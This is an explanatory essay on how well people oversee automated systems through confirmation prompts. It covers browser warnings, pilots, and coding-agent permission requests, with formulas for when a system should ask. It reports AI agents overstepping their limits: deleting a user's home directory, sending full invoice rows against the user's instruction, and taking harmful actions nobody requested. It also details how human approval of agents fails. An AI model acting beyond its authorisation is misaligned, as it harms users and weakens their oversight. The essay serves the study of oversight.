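*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that browser warnings work better than they would if habituation made people ignore warnings regardless of their content. The study used data on 25.4 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, sites that imitate others to steal passwords (phishing), and sites with a faulty certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. The table shows how often people continued to the site.

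| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings for five of the six kinds of warning studied. In earlier laboratory studies, people ignored certificate warnings much more often, at rates that were often well over half. In one study, nearly half the participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

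Akhawe and Felt argue that the gap between the browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings shows how much a warning's design can matter, but some of the gap has other causes. Chrome allowed no exceptions for some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so it didn't repeat a warning that someone had already clicked through. If someone leaves one faulty site and clicks through to another on nine visits, Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, or 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, or 90%.

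Requiring more clicks didn't seem to stop people from bypassing warnings. Chrome's warning about malicious software took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last step of bypassing a certificate warning completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change it. Raskin made a similar point about deleting files.

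The data also show signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the less common expired-certificate error. They also clicked through the common error faster. But repetition may not explain these differences. Some sites always produce the common error, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate on a site that used to work is a surprise.

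Past experience of a site affects how people respond to other warnings too. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that people consistently heeded Chrome's warnings about malicious software on sites they had never visited, but their responses were much less predictable on familiar sites. Relying on past experience is reasonable if the site has always been safe, but criminals sometimes break into well-known sites because people trust them.

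Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning and persuaded more people to turn back. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that few of them understood the threat, and quotes the researchers as saying that they view "comprehension as more important than adherence". For malicious software, adherence may be enough, because the browser's list of dangerous sites is almost always right and designers can steer people towards the safe choice. Steering doesn't help when a confirmation request is meant to find out what the person wants.

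### Is it rational to ignore security warnings?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice may be making a good decision, because following it takes far more effort than the direct harm it prevents would justify. In one of his examples, an attack affects 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours recovering. This averages six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

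Herley also thought nearly all certificate warnings were false alarms. If so, Chrome users, who clicked through 70% of them, lost very little by doing so. Malware warnings were nearly always right, and most people heeded them. The broad pattern in the browser data therefore fits his argument, though it can't explain the differences between browsers.

The argument works less well when the harm is severe or falls on someone else. An average of one second a day could include a few people who lose their savings, and people sensibly pay to avoid risks like that. An infected computer can also be used to attack other people or the owner's employer, and the owner has little reason to consider that harm. Even if there is a good reason to ignore warnings, people may ignore them for a different reason. Vance's students knew which apps to reject and could see the answer in a short list, but they rejected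 fewer of them each week.

Herley's argument is strongest as advice to designers, who tend not to count users' time. If 100 million users each spend five seconds reading a warning, they spend about 139,000 hours in total, so someone should be able to say what harm the warning prevents.

### Windows Vista and cookie banners

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced a feature called User Account Control that asked for approval whenever a program needed full administrator rights. Most people had used earlier versions of Windows with those rights, so any program they ran could change the whole system.

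In October 2008 Microsoft's engineers reported on their blog that people with administrator accounts had approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after the first major update. The engineers worried that people were answering out of habit. Over the same period, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, so asking less often did not make people noticeably more selective. But most prompts probably followed something the user had just chosen to do, so even a careful user would have approved most of them.

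The prompts were useful even when people didn't read them, because they annoyed customers and so gave software companies a reason to write programs that didn't need administrator rights. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from about 775,000 in August 2007 to 168,000 a year later. Windows 7, released in 2009, showed fewer prompts by default.

The questions in European cookie banners have even less to do with why people visited the site. Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, and advertisers use them to track people from site to site. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that more than 60% of popular websites in Europe have displayed cookie notices since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and that visitors quickly became fatigued. Someone who sees three banners a day and takes five seconds to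 deal with each one spends about an hour and a half on them every year.

Many of the companies that show cookie consent banners profit when people say yes. *(Un)informed Consent* tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site and found that designs that steered people had a large effect on what they chose. In another field experiment, with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

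Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed 150 students in two countries different versions of a cookie consent dialog and then asked them about their choices. Students whose version had a default button agreed to cookies for more purposes, were less able to remember what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. A website can record these clicks as consent, but someone who can't remember the choice and regrets it when told what it was has hardly made a decision.

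In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their cookie preferences once in their browser, which would pass them to websites. That would remove most of the repetition, and people might think more carefully about a question they answer only once. This approach can work for cookies because most people's views on tracking vary little from site to site. A single answer would be much riskier for requests to delete files, because the right answer depends on the file.

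## Can people judge the actions a machine asks them to approve?

Someone deciding whether to delete a file usually knows whether they still need it. An action that a machine has chosen is harder to judge, because the person first has to work out what the machine is about to do. Airline pilots prefer management by consent mainly because it keeps them in control, but it does so only if they notice when the machine proposes something wrong.

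### Pilots who consented without seeing the problem

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, air traffic control's instructions about where and how high to fly. Automated systems carried out the clearances if the pilot consented. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in.

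*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), a conference paper on the research, distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself was unsuitable, for example because it required a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or carried out the clearance in an unwanted way.

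Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how some flight computers delete all the height restrictions for a descent when the pilot enters a new landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to obey the restrictions. Pilots often don't check whether the restrictions are still there, because they don't expect a change of runway to affect the restrictions.

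Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits mostly look at the displays that would confirm what they expect. They can notice when the automation does too little, because a change they were looking for is missing, but they may not notice when it does too much, because the extra change may be somewhere they have no reason to look.

In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page that showed an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

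People under time pressure consider less information and tend to stick with one plan. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 bound for Cali, in Colombia, hurriedly accepted an unexpected approach. They entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but the flight computer selected a radio beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around. The crew took nearly a minute to notice the error, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

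Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind the experiment, also found that pilots were worse at noticing conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in automation. Pilots who trust controllers may be slow to question a clearance. It is less clear why distrusting the automation would hurt, but perhaps those pilots used it less and so knew less about what it would do. The result gives little support to the idea that people would judge a machine's proposals better if they trusted it less.

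### Steps and plans

The pilots had to judge eight descents, whereas a programmer working with an AI agent may have to answer hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier, so the share they reject seems to have fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the later figure may cover different users.

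Many people also turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or run it in the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see.

Users reject plans much more often than they reject commands. Claude Code can describe how it intends to do a task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans. One likely reason is that a plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, while a command describes one technical step. A plan also arrives before the agent has done much, so rejecting it wastes little work.

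The gap doesn't prove that people judge plans well. A plan contains many choices, so users have more to disagree with, and they may reject a plan just to ask for a small change. Nobody has reported how many bad plans users approve. Later steps can also be unsafe even after a user approves the plan, since an agent can depart from it or carry it out in a harmful way.

Still, programmers' accounts suggest that they pay more attention to an agent's direction than to the danger of individual steps. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). About half had stepped in because the agent changed more than they had asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands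 may be rarer than misunderstandings. They may also be harder to recognise, because developers have to predict a command's effects rather than compare the agent's work with what they wanted.

### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic tested this kind of prediction directly by planting one dangerous command in each of 1,053 testers' sessions. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the automated check in the table.

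| | Person blocked the command | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers would have added little as a second line of defence, because they caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

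Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits *approval fatigue*, the equivalent of alert fatigue in people who answer confirmation requests. But fatigue from the session can't be the main reason for the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with habits from years of clicking through similar prompts. Some may also have read the command without recognising the danger, which would have been clearer to the people who chose the commands.

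Anthropic has an interest in the result. Another weakness is that the testers had no project of their own at stake. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, much as people in laboratory studies clicked through browser warnings because they felt safe there. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

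A person's main advantage over an automated check is knowing what they meant, but the experiment gave testers little chance to use it. When Anthropic examined real cases that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user who gave the instruction might have caught that error. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers or colleagues depend on.

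Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded them and found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that the problem exists outside the experiment, but users choose their mode and may well choose manual approval for riskier work.

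The biggest gap is that Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the overall rejection rate among ordinary users, a rejection was a weak but real sign of danger, but at 13% they were doing hardly better than chance.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action rejected about 60% of the actions that went too far and only about 6% of the required ones.

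These people could tell the two kinds of action apart. They had only 18 requests to answer, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far, so they had time to be careful and a reason to be. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. 88% let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, probably because the call seemed helpful, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

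### Requests that leave out what matters

In Anthropic's experiment, the danger was visible in the command on the screen, but sometimes a request contains nothing suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so they would need to know what the agent put in the file to see the problem.

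Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In most of the unsafe requests, the problem became visible only in combination with earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
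| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last interface showed the volunteer a statement that the attachment came from the full invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The statement linked to the supporting steps, but the volunteer had to decide whether sending the attachment would break the user's instruction.

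The extra evidence made people more willing to reject both kinds of request, so they may partly have become more suspicious. But they also got better at telling the two kinds apart. The volunteers' d′, a signal detection measure of this ability that is separate from any general tendency to reject, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the organised evidence.

Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence at all. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised version. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the evidence may have helped a good deal, or not at all. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people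 approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

Evidence also takes effort to read. Volunteers rated their workload at about 27 out of 100 with the short description and 43 or 44 with the two fuller interfaces. Their session lasted only about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. If only one request in 100 were unsafe, and people rejected the same shares of safe and unsafe requests as they did in the session, those with the organised evidence would reject about 18 safe requests for every unsafe one. After a few days, most people would probably become less suspicious or stop reading the evidence.

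### Effects that a command doesn't show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would let them do so. Weaknesses in how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the program approve actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information about what the action would do. A few reports involved both.

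One uninformative prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py". Programmers often run commands like this to install software. But the command only tells the computer to run whatever is in setup.py, so someone who approves it without opening the file is agreeing to instructions they haven't seen. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads "~" as short for that directory unless the command marks it as ordinary text. A reviewer could read the whole command and still miss the error.

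Users can also approve more than they realize. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for permission to replace a word in a single file. The user could approve that one edit or let Codex run "sed -i", a command that can change the text of any file, without further approval. A user thinking about the one word could easily give standing permission for a whole class of edits.

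The damage is often obvious afterwards. Users noticed it at once in 83% of the reports that show when they became aware of it. This share is probably too high, since people can't report damage they never discover. But it suggests that users often understand what an action did far better than they could have predicted it. By then they may not be able to undo the damage, since 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss.

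These reports can't show how well prompts work overall, because people rarely report publicly that a prompt prevented a disaster. The larger number for automatic approval also doesn't prove that inattention is the bigger problem. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything automatically. If so, some of those 80 users may have stopped answering because the prompts had never contained much useful information.

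### What programmers say they check

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

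In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely if an agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% if the request is unexpected. Saving attention for these requests is sensible, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance. That would work for a command that plainly deletes a folder, but not for "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what the script will do.

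People may also overestimate how careful they are. Asked a more general question, 70% of the practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the 48% who said they read the requests carefully. Neither figure measures how they behave when they face a deadline late in the day. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

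Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among other developers. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can return to code later, whereas approving an action requires predicting its effects, often in the middle of other work.

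Developers who inspect *diffs*, line-by-line lists of code changes, said they review some actions more closely, including destructive commands and requests to read passwords or other secrets. Inspecting diffs may get them used to looking for concrete changes, or they may just be more careful people. A survey can't separate these explanations.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make people careless. More likely, people who rely heavily on agents both hear more about the risks and approve more actions, and the adjustment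 didn't fully capture how much they rely on them. Either way, warning developers about the dangers may not change how they answer prompts.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer who has approved the same test command 40 times learns little from reading it again. But developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have other safeguards, but the finding is concerning because a missed error in these systems could do serious harm.

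Another danger is that software will treat these approvals as a record of what people want. Some systems use a person's past decisions to predict which permissions they would grant. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than what the person wants.

Yan's experiment supports this warning. Another 35 participants first set rules for the assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67% of them. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said before the simulated day began that the assistant should never take that particular action, yet participants approved 24 of them. Like the other groups, they reported feeling in control. A system that learned from their approvals would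 have learned to take actions they had earlier ruled out.

Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, since an action can look more acceptable during a trip than in a questionnaire. But the result shows that a person's answer depends on when and how the system asks.

### Failing to look and failing to recognise

A person may approve a bad action because they didn't properly read the request, or because they read it and couldn't tell that the action was bad. The chance of catching a bad action is therefore roughly the chance that they read the request properly multiplied by the chance that they recognise the problem when they do.

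Hossain's volunteers had nothing to do but judge requests, so their results give a rough idea of how often people recognise a problem when they are paying attention. They rejected 45% of unsafe requests with a short description and 76% with organised evidence. Suppose a busy programmer, facing similar requests, properly reads one in five and approves the rest:

| Share of unsafe actions caught | Short description | Organised evidence |
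|---|---|---|
| Reads one request in five | 9% | 15% |
| Reads every request | 45% | 76% |

Better evidence alone raises the share of unsafe actions the programmer catches only from 9% to 15%, because the programmer doesn't read most of it. Getting the programmer to read everything raises the share much more, but they still miss over half the unsafe actions if the prompt lacks the necessary facts. The two improvements may also conflict, because fuller evidence takes longer to read, which makes skimming more tempting.

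Inattention probably explains much of the poor result in Anthropic's experiment, because the danger was there to read and people caught even less of it as they saw more prompts. Olson and Sarter's pilots seem to have been hindered more by missing or hard-to-use information than by inattention. They had few decisions to make but often didn't know what the automation would do, though time pressure also limited how much they could check.

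A company that finds its reviewers approving dangerous actions could show them the same requests again, one at a time, when they have no other work to do. If a reviewer now rejects a request they approved earlier, they probably didn't read it properly the first time, and adding detail to the request would be unlikely to help. If they approve it again, they need better information or more expertise, and asking them less often won't be enough.

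## When should a system ask, and when should it act?

A person who catches only one bad action in six may still be worth asking if a mistake would do serious harm. Whether to ask depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much harm it would do, how disruptive the interruption would be and how good the person is at catching mistakes. Researchers have been putting these quantities into formulas since the 1990s, first for office software and more recently for AI agents.

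### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to arrange something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

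Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Asking is usually better than acting if the user doesn't want the action, and a little worse if they do, because it wastes their time. As p rises, the best choice therefore tends to change from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. The table shows where the two thresholds fall for some invented utilities, with 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

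| | Scheduling a meeting | Deleting shared branches |
|---|---|---|
| Act, if wanted / unwanted | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Do nothing, if wanted / unwanted | 0 / 1 | 0.9 / 1 |
| Ask, in either case | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Asking is best when p is between | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.98 |

An agent should be 98% sure before it deletes branches without asking, because an unwanted deletion is far worse than any other possible outcome. For the meeting, 80% is enough.

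The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If they are concentrating on something else and the utility of asking about a meeting falls to 0.6, asking is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the utility falls below 0.5, asking is never best. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves, which is simpler than assigning a utility to every outcome.

An unsure system can also take a smaller action. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. A coding agent could archive old branches instead of deleting them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's thresholds to any number of possible actions, without assuming that asking always falls between doing nothing and acting.

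### What is a request worth?

Horvitz's rule assigns two values to asking, one for when the user wants the action and one for when they don't. This works well for LookOut, whose users know whether they want a meeting. Someone approving an agent's command may not be able to tell whether it is right, so the value of asking them has to depend on how often they catch mistakes.

Suppose an action is right with probability p, a wrong action costs L, and a request costs c. If the system acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, and the person catches a share d of wrong actions, the expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Asking is cheaper when

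d(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the expected harm that the person would prevent. If p = 0.99, L = 1,000 and c = 1, the expected harm without a check is 10, so asking is worthwhile only if d is above 0.1. By this standard, Anthropic's testers would have been worth asking early in a session, when they caught about 17% of dangerous commands, but not after fifty prompts, when they caught about 5%.

When d is low, asking may still be worthwhile if the system can choose better moments to ask. An average p of 0.99 could describe 1,000 actions of which 980 are certainly safe and 20 are as likely to be wrong as right. With d at 0.05, asking about all 1,000 prevents only as much harm as 500 questions cause. Asking about only the 20 doubtful actions prevents the same harm with 20 questions. However, the person would never be asked about a mistake the system was confident in.

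The inequality also leaves out good actions that the person rejects. If they reject a share f of good actions, losing g each time, the right side becomes c + fpg. With f = 0.06 and g = 5, the person in the first example would have to catch about 13% of wrong actions instead of 10%.

A bigger omission is the option of doing nothing. Suppose an action is worth 50 if it is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, and it is right 90% of the time. Acting without asking has an expected value of 45 − 100 = −55. Asking someone who catches 17% of mistakes raises this to −39, but doing nothing is worth 0, which is better than either. The reviewer would have to catch more than 56% of mistakes to make the action worthwhile. A company that only compares acting with a human check to acting without one can easily miss this, and use a weak check to justify an action that the system shouldn't take.

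### Questions whose answers change something

A question is useful only if the answer could change what happens next. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Asking someone who always says yes gives the system permission but no information. That permission doesn't make the action safer, though a company may still want it for legal reasons.

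Agents can also ask open questions about what the user wants. The simplest rule is to ask a fixed number before starting. *Value of Information* (2026) instead has a language model estimate how much an answer would improve the result, and ask only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time. This method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting can also reveal what the user wants, if the user can correct the result. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two chart styles someone prefers, and a wrong choice takes ten seconds to correct. Drawing the more likely chart wastes three seconds on average, so a question that takes five seconds to answer isn't worth asking. The same doubt would justify a much longer conversation before an irreversible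 deletion.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

Many agents carry out tasks with dozens of steps, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Checking every step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, *diagnosed* the problem by reviewing the steps from the beginning. They then *corrected* the first mistake by telling the agent what to do, and waited for it to *redo* the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

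Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the time a task can be expected to take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected remaining time, beyond what the agent needs to run each step once, is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

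C is the time for one check, and P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right. If they are, the only time left is the time after step j, V(j). Otherwise the first mistake is at some step m from i + 1 to j, with probability Q(m), and the sum is over these values of m. The user spends D on each of the m − i steps they look through and F on explaining the correction. The agent spends R on each step it redoes, from m to j. The user has still verified only the steps before m, so the time left after that is V(m − 1).

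V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) across all choices of the next check. A computer can find it by starting at the last step, which always has a check, and working backwards.

A two-step task shows how the trade-off works. Suppose each step is right with probability p, and checking, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The designer has to decide whether to add a check after the first step.

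| What happens | Probability | Effect of the midway check |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right | p² | Adds one unit for the extra check |
| Only the second step is wrong | p(1 − p) | None: the extra check takes one unit, but the user has one step fewer to diagnose |
| The first step is wrong | 1 − p | Saves one unit, because the agent hasn't yet done a second step that it would have to redo |

The midway check saves time on average only if 1 − p is greater than p², which means p must be below about 0.62. This threshold depends heavily on how long the work takes to redo. If redoing a step takes ten units instead of one, the check saves time on average whenever p is below about 0.92.

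### Does checking midway save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in an online shop, an image editor and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the formula placed them and once with a check only at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and for the formula the researchers assumed that the agent got 87.5% to 93% of steps right.

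With the intermediate checks, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a reduction of 13.54%. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks had disrupted their work.

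The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the agent made a mistake in every run used in the comparison. At the accuracy rates in the formula, about a third of runs would have had no mistake, and in those the extra checks would only have taken up time. Seeing an error in six of their seven runs may also have made people keener on checks.

The formula also assumes that d is 1, meaning that people recognise every mistake when they check. But in the preliminary study, people missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials. This matters more in a schedule with several checks, because each one marks the earlier steps as settled. If someone approves a mistake at step 4 and the final result turns out to be wrong, they will start looking for the mistake at step 5.

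More accurate agents need fewer checks. For a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule has a check after almost every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, but only one check at the end if it gets each step right 99% of the time. At 99% accuracy, about 15% of runs would still contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁶), but the user will find it at the end and the agent can redo the work.

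This reasoning fails for steps that nobody can redo. The formula measures only time, so under it a very accurate agent could email the wrong customer or delete a shared branch without a check. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A designer using the earlier inequality can assign a value to the harm and may well reach the same conclusion, if the person checking is likely to notice the mistake.

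Checks should also be closer together where mistakes are more likely. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule put more of its checks there.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, asked where to put a fixed number of reviews if every part of the work is equally difficult. They concluded that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. They assume that an agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to inspect. If a long gap came before a short one, swapping them would leave the total drift the same but move the review between them earlier, when it takes less effort.

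The argument is convincing if the reviewer rereads the whole report each time, but weaker if they read only what is new, as Zhou's users did after a successful check. Early reviews may still be worthwhile in that case, because an agent that has misunderstood the task can go wrong in every later step.

### When each request wears the reviewer down

These formulas treat d as fixed, but people tend to catch fewer mistakes as requests pile up. The cost of a request therefore includes the harm it does to the person's later answers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

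r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has answered, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Their catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests in total.

Turan collected 125 possible actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult, and labelled them by hand. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, and a language model scored the rest. The simulated system asked the reviewer about every action that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduced the number of requests but let more dangerous actions through without review.

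| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them, because harmless requests used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived. In a simpler example, an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them bad, and a filter picks out 40 that include eight of the bad ones. If C is 25 and the bad actions are spread evenly, a reviewer who sees only those 40 catches 94% of the eight bad ones, or about 7.5. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches only 56% of the ten, or about 5.6.

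This works only if the filter can tell risky actions from safe ones. If it picked 40 actions at random, only about four would be bad, and the reviewer would catch fewer than four. Under Turan's formula, a system that can't tell them apart protects people best by asking about everything, even though this exhausts the reviewer.

Turan's result comes from a simulation. Turan chose the slope and minimum of the fatigue curve instead of measuring them, and acknowledges that real people make mistakes even when fresh. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, whereas a real one can take a break. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so 64% and 72% are not suitable targets.

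Asking less often may still help. If the reviewer in the simpler example caught 17% of bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch about 1.4 bad actions with the filter and 1.1 without it. Most of the bad actions would get through either way.

### Learning when to hand over a decision

Some systems hand the whole decision to a person instead of asking them to approve the machine's. A moderation system, for example, can remove a post itself or leave the choice to a moderator. Early systems of this kind handed over any case in which the machine's confidence was low, a rule that goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow in 1957. That rule does not account for whether the person would do any better. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system also learns from past cases how often the person is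 right. In the basic version, it hands over a case if the person is more likely than the machine to get it right.

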